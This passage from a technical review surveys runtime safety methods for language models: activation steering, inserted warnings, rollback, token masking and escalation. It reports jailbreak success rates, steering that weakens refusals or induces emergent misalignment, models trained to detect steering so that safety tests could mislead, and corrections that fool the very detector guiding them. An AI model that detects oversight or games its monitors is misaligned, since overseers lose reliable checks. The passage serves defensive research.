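and the corrected state is h_(t−1) + u*.

Suppose, for the straight boundary in the last example, that α is 0.1 and the state moved from (0.6, 0.8), on the boundary, to (0, 0). The model's own change lowered b by 5, and the condition requires a rise of 0.5, so the correction has to raise b by 5.5. It moves the state to (0.66, 0.88), just inside the safe region. If the state was already at (0, 0) one token earlier, the correction raises b by only 0.5 and moves the state to (0.06, 0.08), which is still unsafe. One update may therefore not be enough, and the software repeats the calculation at the next token.

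BarrierSteer's formula makes steering fast. An earlier method, SaP, also moves hidden states back inside learned boundaries, but its boundaries are straight and it searches for each correction by trial steps. On Qwen2-1.5B, BarrierSteer took 2.4 milliseconds for each token it steered, while SaP took 191. Writing a full set of test answers took 39.4 seconds with BarrierSteer and 35.3 without it.

### Combining several boundaries

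An operator may want separate boundaries for privacy, violence, fraud and so on. BarrierSteer merges K of them into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln( Σ_k e^(−κ b_k(h)) )

B is never higher than the lowest b_k, so if B is at least 0, every boundary is satisfied. A smaller κ makes the merged boundary stricter by putting B further below the lowest b_k. With two boundaries at 0.5 and 2, B is 0.30 when κ is 1 and almost exactly 0.5 when κ is 10.

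Tran and colleagues trained 14 boundaries on Qwen2-1.5B, one for each category of harm in a public dataset. Without steering, 22.8% of answers were harmful. A single boundary lowered this to 4.7% on average, even though most of the test prompts came from other categories. Using all 14 together lowered it to 0.9%, compared with 2.9% when the boundaries were straight.

Some of the benefit of combining boundaries may come from steering harder. This test used a κ of 0.01, so if all 14 boundaries have the same value b, B is b − ln(14)/0.01, or about b − 264. A slight violation therefore counts as a huge one and gets a correspondingly large correction. In a separate test on Gemma-2-9B with four boundaries, lowering κ from 100 to 1 cut the MMLU score from 71% to 44%. Tran and colleagues report only the share of harmful answers for the test with 14 boundaries, so the effect on ordinary answers is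 unknown.

### What the theorem guarantees

Tran and colleagues prove that each update satisfies the control-barrier condition for B, so a state inside the learned safe region stays there and a state outside it moves towards it. They assume in the proof that hidden states change smoothly and that the step from one token to the next is a good local approximation of that change.

The theorem concerns the learned boundary between safe and harmful states and does not guarantee safe text. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may count some harmful states as safe, because it is learned from a finite set of examples. They also acknowledge that the model's later layers and the choice of tokens can still turn a state on the safe side into harmful text. A corrected state also needs an independent check, because the correction was designed to raise the same score that triggered the alarm.

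### How well BarrierSteer worked

Tran and colleagues tested the method on 80 HarmBench tasks held out of training. The fixed attacks in the table are of the same nine kinds as those in the training data. The adaptive attack was not in the training data, and it searches for prompts that work against the defended model.

| Model | Fixed attacks, no defence | Fixed attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
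|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

BarrierSteer's success against fixed attacks evidently depends heavily on how it chooses the direction and size of each correction, as well as on when it intervenes. On Gemma, Tran and colleagues also tested the learned boundary as only a trigger for the older methods. Attack success was 18.2% with triggered activation addition and 12.5% with triggered ablation, compared with 0% for BarrierSteer.

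The results against the adaptive attack are much less consistent. Gemma's 53% attack success rate is an average with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so the improvement from 70% with no defence is doubtful. Plain ablation did better, at 32%, though with the heavy losses described earlier. The paper also gives the strength behind its main results as 0.01, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match those it lists elsewhere for 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded against Gemma 73% of the time, slightly more than with no defence.

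Raising the strength blocks more adaptive attacks but damages ordinary answers. The table gives the results for Qwen2-1.5B.

| Strength α | Adaptive attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62% | 28% | 56% | 24.9% |
| 0.01 (default) | 25% | 29% | 56% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 60% | 50% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 3% | 77% | 38% | 7.3% |

The damage can also increase suddenly as the strength rises. On Ministral-8B, raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.2 increased over-refusal from 21% to 68% and cut the GSM8K score from 63% to 10%. An operator could not safely reuse a strength tuned on one model for another.

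Tran and colleagues claim that BarrierSteer preserves the model's usefulness, but on Qwen2-1.5B the GSM8K score falls by almost half even at the default strength. It falls to about the same level at a tenth of that strength, and with activation addition, ablation and SaP. Similar losses from such different corrections suggest a shared cause, perhaps in the steering or testing software. Until someone finds it, the claim doesn't hold for mathematics on this model.

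### Steering on a forecast

BarrierSteer evaluates the current hidden state, whereas Karnik and Bansal's method, BRT-Align, estimates whether the answer will become harmful later. BRT-Align is based on reachability analysis, which engineers use to find the situations from which a vehicle or aircraft would end up in danger. They call the set of such situations a backward reachable tube. For a language model, the equivalent is the set of hidden states from which the model, without intervention, will go on to write harmful text.

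Karnik and Bansal define a safety score ℓ that is positive for acceptable text and zero or negative for offensive text. The value of a state is the lowest score anywhere in the rest of the answer:

V(h_t) = min ℓ(h_k), over all k from t to the end

If the remaining tokens would score 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, the value V is already −0.2 at the first of them, although the text is still harmless. The future scores are unknown while the model writes, so BRT-Align trains a small neural network on finished answers to predict V. In the main version, training works backwards through each answer, setting the value at each token to roughly the lower of that token's score and the next token's value. BRT-Align follows only the most likely continuation, whereas StreamGuard averages over many possible ones.

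When the predicted value falls below a threshold, the software tries small random shifts to the hidden state, all within a fixed distance, and applies the one with the highest predicted value.

Karnik and Bansal report that the monitor anticipates offensive text 7 to 10 tokens ahead. They base this on the average position of the first alarm, which was between about the 7th and the 12th token, depending on the model. These positions don't measure lead time, because the offensive words may follow the alarm immediately or much later. In one of their examples, though, the alarm clearly comes before the insult.

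Early detection also produced many false alarms. On Llama 2 7B, the main version of the monitor detected 98.5% of offensive answers but also flagged 25% of inoffensive ones. A simpler version, trained only on how each answer ended, detected 96% and flagged 16%. If either version were used to trigger steering at those settings, many harmless answers would be altered.

Steering with the main version made 54% to 85% of previously offensive answers inoffensive. The rate was 67% for the largest model, gpt-oss-20b. The same classifier, trained on tweets, labeled the training data and scored the results, so these rates may partly reflect its errors. Some of the new answers are inoffensive only because they make little sense. One from Llama 2 replaces a violent passage with a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". The tests also covered only offensive language,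 which is easier to avoid by changing the subject than, for example, bad medical advice.

### Side effects in larger models

Steering one behaviour often changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the rest in three open models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. The effects were also regular enough to predict, which could help a developer decide which behaviours to test before using a correction.

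Steering a model for one purpose can also weaken its refusals. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes steering directions learned from harmless data, some meant to make a model more compliant and others to make it write in JSON, a common data format. Both kinds made jailbreaks considerably more successful. They lowered the probability of the words that usually open a refusal and moved the hidden states of harmful prompts closer to those of harmless ones.

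*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found similar damage in an audit of six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In one example, steering towards "self-awareness" gave an attack success rate of 42%, which rose to 80% when combined with simple attacks. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a narrow change makes a model misbehave much more broadly. The steered models could give more usable harmful answers than models with modified weights.

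The directions in these studies were not meant to make answers safer, so the results don't show that a safety correction would make them less safe. But if an operator also steers for style or format, that steering could undo the safety correction. The best evidence on safety steering in larger models is Lu and colleagues' result on Llama 3.3 70B. They note that they tested no frontier models, and they switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the effect on a model that reasons at length before answering is unknown.

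### Whether a model can detect steering

Developers also use steering in safety tests, usually assuming that the model cannot detect it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, show that a model can learn to detect it. They trained seven open models to report whether someone had added a vector to their hidden states and which concept it represented, such as "London". They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others.

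The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the added vectors and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. Llama 3 70B detected 86.9%. In the main test, none of the seven models reported a vector when none had been added. Before training, no model detected more than about 8%, so ordinary models do not reliably have this ability.

Detection depended on the vector's strength and direction. Gemma 2 9B detected almost no vectors at strengths below 1 and more than 90% of them at a strength of 2. It also detected vectors built by other methods if they pointed in nearly the same direction as its training vectors, but it detected at most 9% of vectors that pointed in other directions. Fonseca Rivera and Africa added fixed vectors, whereas BarrierSteer's corrections vary from token to token, so a model trained on fixed vectors might not detect them.

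A model that can detect steering could in principle behave differently while being steered, which would make the tests misleading. But in Fonseca Rivera and Africa's experiments, training five models to detect steering made all of them easier to steer towards wrong answers to factual questions. For Gemma, the rate of these answers under steering rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. One reason is that strong steering often made the original models produce nonsense, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

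The training also did harm even without steering. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of a set of harmful requests, up from 1%, and Gemma's GSM8K score fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the size of the weight changes by a tenth raised Gemma's score only to 33.2%, although the model still detected every vector in that test.

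## Correcting the output through inserted text and constrained sampling

Software can also correct an answer by adding words to the unfinished text, forcing a special token that changes what the model does next, deleting a passage and having the model write it again, or blocking certain tokens before the model picks the next one. These methods don't edit the model's hidden states, but they still require more control over generation than many commercial services give customers. They also cannot take back text that a user has already read.

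| Correction | What the serving software must allow | Text already on the user's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a warning | Stopping the model, adding text to its output and resuming from there | Stays, so the warning should come before the final answer |
| Force a trigger token | The same, plus a model fine-tuned to respond to the token | Stays |
| Roll back and sample again | Deleting recent tokens and restoring the model's earlier state | Stays, so recent text has to wait in a hidden buffer |
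| Forbid tokens | Changing the token probabilities at each step | No problem arises, because the forbidden text never appears |

### One code draft in SecReason

Reasoning models usually draft a program in their reasoning before they deliver it. *SecReason* (Han, Sun et al., 2026) uses the time between draft and delivery to repair security flaws. In tests of six open models, between 52% and almost 100% of the delivered lines had already appeared word for word in the reasoning, depending on the model and the test. After finishing the draft, the models wrote another 203 to 6,028 tokens on average before delivering the code.

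In one task, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix typed by a user. Early in its reasoning, the model listed # and ? as characters that a valid prefix cannot contain. But the check in its draft rejected only slashes and empty prefixes, so a user could still redirect the program to another site. Without SecReason, the model reviewed the draft, concluded that the check was sufficient and delivered the draft unchanged.

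SecReason scans such a draft while the model is writing it. A parser, which works out the grammatical structure of code, identifies each statement as soon as it is complete. SecReason immediately applies security rules that need only one statement, such as a rule against an outdated encryption function. Other rules trace data through several statements, for instance from a user's input to a database query. SecReason applies those when a relevant function or a block of code ends, and again when the model stops writing.

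When a rule matches, SecReason stops the model and adds a warning to the reasoning. The warning names the weakness, quotes the faulty code, suggests a remedy and ends with "Fix it while keeping the functionality." SecReason then sends the request, the reasoning so far and the warning back to the model as one continuous text. A server that stores its earlier computations has to process only the new words. In the web-address task, the model then repaired the check and delivered the corrected version. If a flaw persists, the same rule can interrupt the model up to three times.

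Like other reasoning monitors, SecReason needs the full reasoning as the model writes it. Han and colleagues had to run the models on their own server for the repair tests, because they could not intervene partway through an answer on the remote services they used for the detection tests.

### How much SecReason detects and repairs

To measure detection, Han and colleagues replayed the text that the six models generated while writing 888 working programs. Tests found security flaws in 324 of the programs. SecReason flagged 323 of these, 299 of them during the reasoning. The typical first alarm came with 54% to 82% of the text still to come. SecReason also raised alarms during the reasoning for 70 of the 564 secure programs. In 45 of those cases, the draft was vulnerable at the time and the model later fixed it without help, which leaves 25 false alarms.

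This detection rate would not hold on new tasks, because a language model wrote the security rules after seeing programs from the same 173 tasks. When Han and colleagues wrote rules from a random half of the tasks, the rules caught 97% of the flaws in that half and 7% in the other half. The standard public rules for Semgrep, the scanner inside SecReason, caught 36.7%.

The repair tests covered two models and used only tasks on which the model had produced a working but insecure program at least once in five attempts. The table gives the share of runs that ended in secure, working code. "Repair afterwards" means scanning the finished answer with the same rules and asking the model to write it again.

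| Model and test set | No help | Security reminder in the prompt | Repair afterwards | SecReason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CWEval | 14.4% | 66.2% | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen, SecCodeBench | 10.8% | 57.4% | 67.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemma, CWEval | 4.5% | 63.9% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Gemma, SecCodeBench | 8.6% | 55.5% | 77.3% | 81.4% |

Warning the model early improves the success rate only slightly over repairing afterwards, and on Gemma the difference could be due to chance. The larger benefit is that early warnings use fewer tokens. Repairing afterwards used 1.5 to 2.4 times as many. Scanning added at most 3.2% to generation time, and the warnings and repairs added 10% to 60% to the number of tokens the models wrote without help.

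The quality of the rules matters far more than the timing. With the public Semgrep rules, only 27.7% of Qwen's runs and 23.2% of Gemma's ended in secure, working code, and most of the insecure programs had never triggered a warning. The wording of the warning also matters. When Han and colleagues removed the suggested remedy, success fell by 20 points on Qwen and 26 on Gemma.

Most of SecReason's remaining failures were programs that no longer worked. Of 765 runs, 10 ended in insecure code and 110 in broken code, often because the repair called a function missing from the installed version of a library. Runs where a warning interrupted an unfinished block of code succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 89% for the others. Waiting for the end of the block might therefore help, though the success rate may be lower because these interruptions happen more often on harder tasks.

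False warnings did less damage when they came during the model's reasoning than when they came after it had delivered its code. Han and colleagues deliberately weakened some rules so that they would match correct code. The share of broken programs rose by at most 4 percentage points with SecReason, which warns during reasoning, and by up to 11 with repair after delivery. In the runs the researchers examined, the models explicitly rejected 45% of SecReason's false warnings. When the same kind of warning arrived as a new request after delivery, the models usually treated it as an instruction and rewrote correct code.

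### Models respond to doubt but rarely raise it

Having the model detect its own mistakes would be simpler. The security reminder in the table above was one attempt at this, an instruction to reread the draft and fix any weaknesses. Han and colleagues read all 187 programs that were still insecure. In 72% of them, the model had identified the danger in its reasoning but then left the flaw in place or fixed only part of it.

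When models make an error in mathematics, they often give no sign of it. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested detection and repair separately on four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models made 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems and stated after each step how confident they were in that step and in the solution so far. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the first wrong step. Theron kept 2,017 solutions that contained an error, all from problems that the same model sometimes solved.

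At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence in their solution was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by 10 points or more in 8.7% of Llama's errors and in no more than 1.6% of the other models'. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence distinguished wrong steps from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56, close to guessing.

To test repair, Theron cut solutions off after the wrong step, replaced the stated confidence with a different number and let the model continue. In half the conditions, the prompt also told the model to re-examine earlier steps if its confidence in the solution was below 50%. Theron repeated the procedure after correct steps to measure the harm from a false alarm. The two experiments produced 27,568 continuations. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer with the extra instruction.

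| Model | Wrong step, 95% inserted | Wrong step, 10% inserted | Correct step, 95% inserted | Correct step, 10% inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 38.0% | 89.8% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.6% | 32.5% | 76.2% | 53.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.9% | 9.4% | 69.3% | 58.3% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 3.5% | 38.5% | 90.3% | 81.2% |

Theron concludes that the models solve fewer than 40% of these cases even when someone else has located the error. The two exceptions are both from Phi-4, which recovered 43.0% of the time without the extra instruction and 42.5% with it when the software added a sentence saying that the step contained an error.

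These results favour pairing an outside detector with correction by the model. The model's own confidence is almost useless for detecting errors, but it can sometimes find another approach once an outside detector flags one. The detector doesn't need to identify the right answer, since the inserted 10% contained no information about what had gone wrong.

The detector does need to be right often enough. If doubt raises the success rate by G points after a wrong step and lowers it by D points after a correct one, inserting it helps overall when the share of alarms that are right exceeds

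D / (G + D)

For Llama, G is 15.9 and D is 22.8, so at least 59% of alarms must be right. The figure is 81% for Mistral, 28% for Qwen and 21% for Phi-4. In the pharmacy's table of errors, 45% of alarms were right. A detector of that quality would improve Qwen's and Phi-4's mathematics but worsen Llama's and Mistral's.

The true thresholds may be somewhat higher, because Theron compared doubt with an inserted 95% confidence rather than with unaltered text. Qwen recovered from 26.2% of errors with its own stated confidence left in place, compared with 23.0% with the inserted 95%, which would put its threshold nearer 33%. Theron tested no large models and none trained for long reasoning. The models' hidden states may also contain signs of doubt that are not reflected in their stated confidence, and a probe might detect them.

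Researchers have tried similar insertions for safety. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026), the software scores each reasoning step and uses the score to decide when to reject the step and add "Wait, think safely". The method in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) inserts a reminder whenever the model's next-token probabilities become concentrated on a few options, a sign that the model is committing to a course. This method has no harm detector, so harmless reasoning gets reminders too. The paper calls their effect there negligible, but the losses after correct steps in Theron's study are a reason to check this for each model.

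### Trigger tokens that a model has learned

An ordinary warning relies on the model to respond sensibly. *NeuReasoner* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains the response in advance. Small neural networks monitor selected neurons in the model's middle layer for patterns that accompany a faulty step or reasoning that goes in circles. When one detects such a pattern, the software forces the next token to be the trigger token assigned to that type of failure, and the model writes a diagnosis and then a correction.

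Dong and colleagues built the training data from a public set of worked solutions. GPT-5 rewrote selected steps to contain a failure. The trigger, a diagnosis, a correction and the rest of the original solution followed each rewritten step. During fine-tuning, the researchers left the trigger out of the loss, so the model learned to continue from the trigger but not to produce it. The monitor therefore decides when to insert it.

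A third monitor looks for questions so easy that long reasoning wastes tokens. When it finds one, the software corrects the output without any training by inserting "Okay, I have finished thinking."

Across six open reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, NeuReasoner raised accuracy by 0.3 to 7.8 points on tests of mathematics, science and programming, and used 20% to 63% fewer tokens. Dong and colleagues also switched off parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On MATH500, a subset of MATH, a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters originally scored 93.3%. It scored 93.5% with all the monitors off, so fine-tuning by itself evidently added very little, and 96.3% with them on.

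Almost all of the token savings came from the untrained sentence. Without the monitor for easy questions, accuracy was still 95.8%, but the average answer grew from 1,318 tokens to 2,389, about as long as the original model's.

A trained trigger makes the response more predictable than a warning does, but it cannot indicate which line is faulty. The developer also has to fine-tune every model that uses it. Dong and colleagues did not test whether a trigger could also interrupt a harmful answer.

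### Rolling back and sampling again

Rollback predates most of these methods. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, cite RAIN, a 2023 method in which a model evaluates its own text and rewinds when the result is unsafe. Other early methods trained the model to write a special reset token after harmful text and then refuse. A later method, BSAFE, trained models to backtrack and let developers adjust this behavior for each category of harm. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), BSAFE's training data made ordinary answers considerably worse. The paper proposes new data that preserves their quality.

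More recent systems often leave judging the output to a separate guard. *CARE* (Hu, Huang et al., 2025) keeps the newest 40 tokens in a buffer hidden from the user, and a guard checks the text every 20 tokens. After an alarm, the software empties the buffer, restores the model's state from before those tokens and has the model rewrite the passage, up to five times, while the user notices only a pause.

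On BeaverTails, a set of safety test prompts, resampling alone reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers only from 12.3% without correction to 10.1%. The rate fell to 4.5% when the software also prompted the model to criticise its previous attempt, beginning "oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This apology fills the empty buffer, so the user reads it as part of the answer.

A formula in Xu, Zhang and colleagues' *SafeSpec* (2026) helps explain why resampling alone is weak. If each new sample has a probability p of being safe, the chance that at least one of K samples is safe is

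1 − (1 − p)^K

If each sample has a 5% chance of being safe, eight samples include a safe one only 34% of the time. If an inserted reminder or a longer rollback raises that chance to 30%, eight samples include a safe one 94% of the time. Hu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. With a 20-token buffer, the rate of harmful answers levelled off at about 4.5% however many retries they allowed. Larger buffers with a single retry brought the rate down to about 1%, but the average wait was 120 tokens.

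SafeSpec applies the idea to speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts text and a large one checks it. When a probe on the large model flags a segment, SafeSpec deletes it, inserts a reminder to end with a refusal if the text is harmful, and keeps whichever of several new drafts the probe scores as safest. On Qwen3-32B, Xu and colleagues report a 15% reduction in attack success, while harmless requests still ran about twice as fast as without the small model. Because of the reminder, many of the "recovered" answers may be refusals. Choosing the highest-scoring draft also favours harmful drafts that the probe wrongly rates as safe.

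Kang and colleagues roll back one claim at a time, usually about a sentence long. This took under 5 seconds per answer, compared with more than 40 for writing ten full answers and choosing the safest. A small example contradicts their theorem that the results have the same distribution as if the software had discarded every complete answer that the guard rejected.

Rolling back only the latest claim can leave in place an opening that usually leads to unsafe text. Suppose half of all answers open with claim A and half with claim B, and the guard approves both. After A, 90% of continuations are unsafe, and after B none are. Discarding each unsafe answer and starting over would leave A in one answer out of 11. Rolling back a single claim leaves A in half of them, because the software never resamples the opening. The main safety scores in *C-SafeGen* come from the same guard that triggers the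 rollbacks, so they don't measure the harm it misses.

Deleting a mistake before correcting it can lower the success rate. When Han and colleagues cut the text back to the last boundary of a code block before inserting SecReason's warning, Gemma's success rate fell from 88.3% to 79.7%, and Qwen's showed no clear change. A faulty draft contains most of what the model needs for a repair, whereas a half-written harmful answer mainly makes the model more likely to continue it.

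Rollback also needs a limit, because a case that keeps failing could otherwise loop forever. The software in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) rolls back faulty code and may use at most twice the normal maximum number of tokens. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) caps inserted reminders at three per prompt. Once a case reaches the limit, a safety layer would escalate it.

### Forbidding tokens when a complete list exists

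Language models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can register one of these invented names and wait for someone to install it. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) prevents the model from writing such names in installation commands. This is possible because PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, has a complete list of valid names, which contained 706,618 at the time of testing.

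PackMonitor reads the output and starts checking every possible next token against the list only once the model begins an installation command. If the list contained only "numpy", "numba" and "pandas", and the model had written "num", PackMonitor would allow tokens that continue towards "numpy" or "numba" and set the scores of all others to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. The model could end the name only once it matched a complete entry. PackMonitor builds the structure for 700,000 names once and stores it, rather than rebuilding it at every request.

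In tests on five open models, PackMonitor cut the share of recommended packages that were invented from 3.3%–8.4% to zero. In a separate test, fine-tuning, the strongest alternative, still left 2.7% of packages invented on one model and 10.3% on another. PackMonitor added 0.06 to 0.58 seconds to the average response time, an increase of 7% to 28%.

The guarantee is only that a name is on the list. If the model has already written "google-", the software can steer it only to a real package whose name begins that way, which may not be the one the user needs. A malicious package that someone has already registered also passes the check.

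Most harms have no equivalent of the PyPI list, because nobody can write down every dangerous sentence. The pharmacy could restrict its assistant to the names of drugs it stocks, so that it never invents one. But whether "give her one more tablet" is safe depends on the patient, which a list can't capture, so the pharmacy still has to check that sentence with a classifier that can be wrong.

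## Deciding when to escalate

In the pharmacy example, the rewritten sentence warned against extra tablets "except on bad nights" and scored 0.74 against a threshold of 0.70, so the software detected that the correction had failed. If the same sentence had scored 0.68, the software would have released it, and the monitor's records would not have distinguished it from a sentence that the correction had made safe.

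Few published systems combine correction with escalation, so the evidence on when to escalate comes partly from a tool that repairs formatting and partly from commercial cascades that block answers without trying to correct them.

### Why the steering score cannot judge the correction

When a detector guides a correction, the correction improves that detector's score by construction. BarrierSteer calculates the shift that its own learned boundary requires, so a better value afterwards shows only that the calculation worked, and the value would improve just as much if the boundary had nothing to do with harm.

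Suppose a detector computes a risk score of x + y and raises an alarm when the score is above 2. Here x measures how dangerous the advice is, and y measures harmless wording that was common in the harmful training examples. An answer at (3, 1) scores 4. The smallest shift that lowers the score to 2 subtracts 1 from each number, which moves the answer to (2, 0). This halves the score but reduces x by only a third. If advice is dangerous whenever x is above 1, the answer is still dangerous but no longer raises an alarm. A detector trained on other data that gave no weight to y, and raised an alarm whenever x was above 1, would still flag it.

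Real detectors can rely heavily on y. The probes that flagged harmless questions about killing a Python process were responding to vocabulary, so a correction based on such a probe could succeed by changing the vocabulary.

Rewriting the text has a milder version of the same problem. The software keeps whichever draft passes, and some drafts pass because the detector is wrong, though rewriting doesn't push the hidden state toward a better detector score. If the detector misses 5% of harmful drafts and the model writes only harmful ones, a single rewrite passes 5% of the time. With five rewrites and independent misses, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

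### Checking again with a different detector

The re-check needs a detector that was not used in the correction. It should check the request and the corrected text, not just the adjusted hidden state, because a state on the safe side of a boundary can still produce harmful text. If a probe guided the steering, a text classifier is the obvious choice because its errors overlap only partly with a probe's.

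A good second detector can greatly change the estimated chance that a corrected answer is still harmful. Suppose that 8% of alarms are right, as in the earlier example of a service with rare harm, and that correction works in 80% of the truly harmful cases. The chance that a corrected answer is still harmful is then 0.08 × 0.2, or 1.6%. Suppose also that the second detector flags 90% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. If it flags the corrected answer, the chance of harm rises to 59%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 0.16%. Running the original detector again would leave the estimate close to 1.6%, because the correction has already brought its score below the threshold.

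These figures assume that the two detectors fail on different cases. Detectors that share training data or started as the same language model may fail on the same cases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, the company tries to avoid this overlap by training the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards".

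Tests of a later OpenAI model show why the separation matters. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused the requests in one biology benchmark when the separate biology classifiers were switched off. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of the requests without the classifiers. This is one benchmark, but a second layer with the same weaknesses as the model would not have helped in this case.

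A correction can also fail by making the answer useless. Strong steering made some models refuse harmless requests or write nonsense, and both will usually pass a harm detector. The re-check should therefore also test whether the answer still addresses the question. Davaripour's shutdown experiment included a crude test like this, which rejected any correction that moved the model's probability away from the two valid answers.

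### How many retries to allow

Each failed correction is evidence that the next one will fail too. Suppose half of the flagged answers come from cases that a retry fixes 80% of the time, and the other half from cases that no retry can fix. The first attempt fixes 40% of the answers. Most of the fixable cases are then gone, so the second attempt fixes only 13% of the remaining answers, and the third fixes 3% of those still left. After two failures, further attempts mostly add delay and give the detector more chances to miss a harmful draft.

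An operator can measure this decline by recording the success rate separately for each attempt, as judged by the independent detector. Published limits of three to five attempts look like rules of thumb. The best limit probably depends on whether successive attempts differ. The operator learns little from repeating the same correction, but a stronger correction or a longer rollback may fix a case that earlier attempts could not.

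Cruz (2026), in *ATLAS-RTC*, describes a controller that strengthens its corrections in steps. Cruz built it to make a model produce well-formed output, such as JSON that another program can read. It has no detector for harmful content. At every token, the controller computes two numbers between 0 and 1. One comes from fixed rules about broken formatting and uncertainty, and the other from a small classifier that predicts whether the output will end up invalid. The controller takes the higher of the two as the risk and chooses an action from this ladder:

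| Action, from lowest to highest risk | What the software does |
|---|---|
| None | Leaves the token scores alone |
| Bias | Raises or lowers the scores of certain tokens |
| Temperature | Makes the model more likely to pick its top choices |
| Mask | Rules out tokens that would break the format |
| Rollback | Deletes the last few tokens and tries again with a stronger bias and a strict mask |

The controller intervenes mainly where the format dictates what comes next, such as a bracket or a field name. It leaves the model freer to fill in the contents, because Cruz found that interfering there corrupted the output. The controller made about 0.8 corrections per run on average. It never went back more than three tokens, and most successful recoveries needed only one rollback.

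Cruz tested the ladder on Qwen2.5-7B, with 60 attempts at calling each of three software tools. The overall share of calls that were valid on the first attempt rose from 20.6% to 58.3%. (The paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 28.3%, but the counts in the results match 20.6%.) The share rose from 0% to 96.7% for a search tool and from 45.0% to 78.3% for a database tool, but fell from 16.7% to 0% for an email tool.

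The email result is a good argument for limiting internal correction. The calls usually failed because the model had left out a required field, and a controller that enforces formatting cannot supply missing content. With the controller on, the average email call took 3.4 seconds instead of 1.5, and none succeeded. The ladder has no step above rollback, so the calls stayed with a model that could not complete them.

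A safety layer could also start with the weakest action, but the finding that one short rollback is enough probably doesn't carry over. A misplaced bracket is a local error, and software can check the repair against an exact rule. A harmful answer may have gone wrong in its opening sentence, which a short rollback might not reach, and there is no exact rule for checking whether a repair has made it safe.

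### Weighing the harm against the cost

After correction, escalating is worthwhile when the expected remaining harm exceeds the cost:

(1 − q) × p × H > C

Here p is the chance that the alarm was right, q is the chance that the correction worked if the alarm was right, H is the harm the answer would do, and C is the loss from escalating, measured in the same units as H. C includes computing, the user's wait and any good answers that the next check blocks by mistake.

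With the invented figures above, p is 0.08 and q is 0.8. Let C be 5. If H is 1,000, the expected remaining harm is 0.2 × 0.08 × 1,000 = 16, which is more than C, so the layer should escalate. If H is 100, the expected remaining harm is 1.6, which is less than C, so the layer should not escalate. The break-even value of H is about 313. A service could therefore escalate a possible error about drug doses and let a possible insult through, even if the two alarms were equally reliable.

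The least reliable number is usually q. An operator who measures it with the same detector that guided the steering might get 0.99. At an H of 1,000, the expected harm would then appear to be only 0.8, and the layer would release the answer. If the true value of q were 0.5, the expected harm would be 40.

Re-checking the corrected answer with a different detector can reverse both original decisions. If the detector flags the answer, the chance of harm is 59%, so the expected harm is 59 even when H is only 100. If it clears the answer, the expected harm is about 1.6 when H is 1,000. If the detector takes little compute, it makes sense to run it on every corrected answer before applying the rule.

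The rule assumes that escalation removes all remaining harm. If the next check catches only 70% of harmful answers, the left side should be multiplied by 0.7, which lowers the 16 to about 11. The rule also treats each alarm separately, although expected harm accumulates over a conversation. Four alarms with an expected harm of 1.6 each add up to 6.4, so together they can justify one escalation even when none of them does alone.

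OpenAI reasons similarly in its system card for GPT-5.6. It expects that someone trying to cause serious biological harm would need repeated, tailored help, so it worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer. Accounts that reach set risk thresholds can receive a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. This reasoning is sensible if the harm requires many answers, but it would work poorly in a case like the pharmacy's, where one wrong sentence about tablets could cause harm.

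### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's production system doesn't try to correct the answer before escalating, so q is 0 in the cost rule. C is small because the next check is only another classifier. Both facts favour escalating on weak suspicion, and the system escalates about one exchange in 18.

When the system's probe flags an exchange, a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the request and the answer together. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two logits into a final score:

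z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

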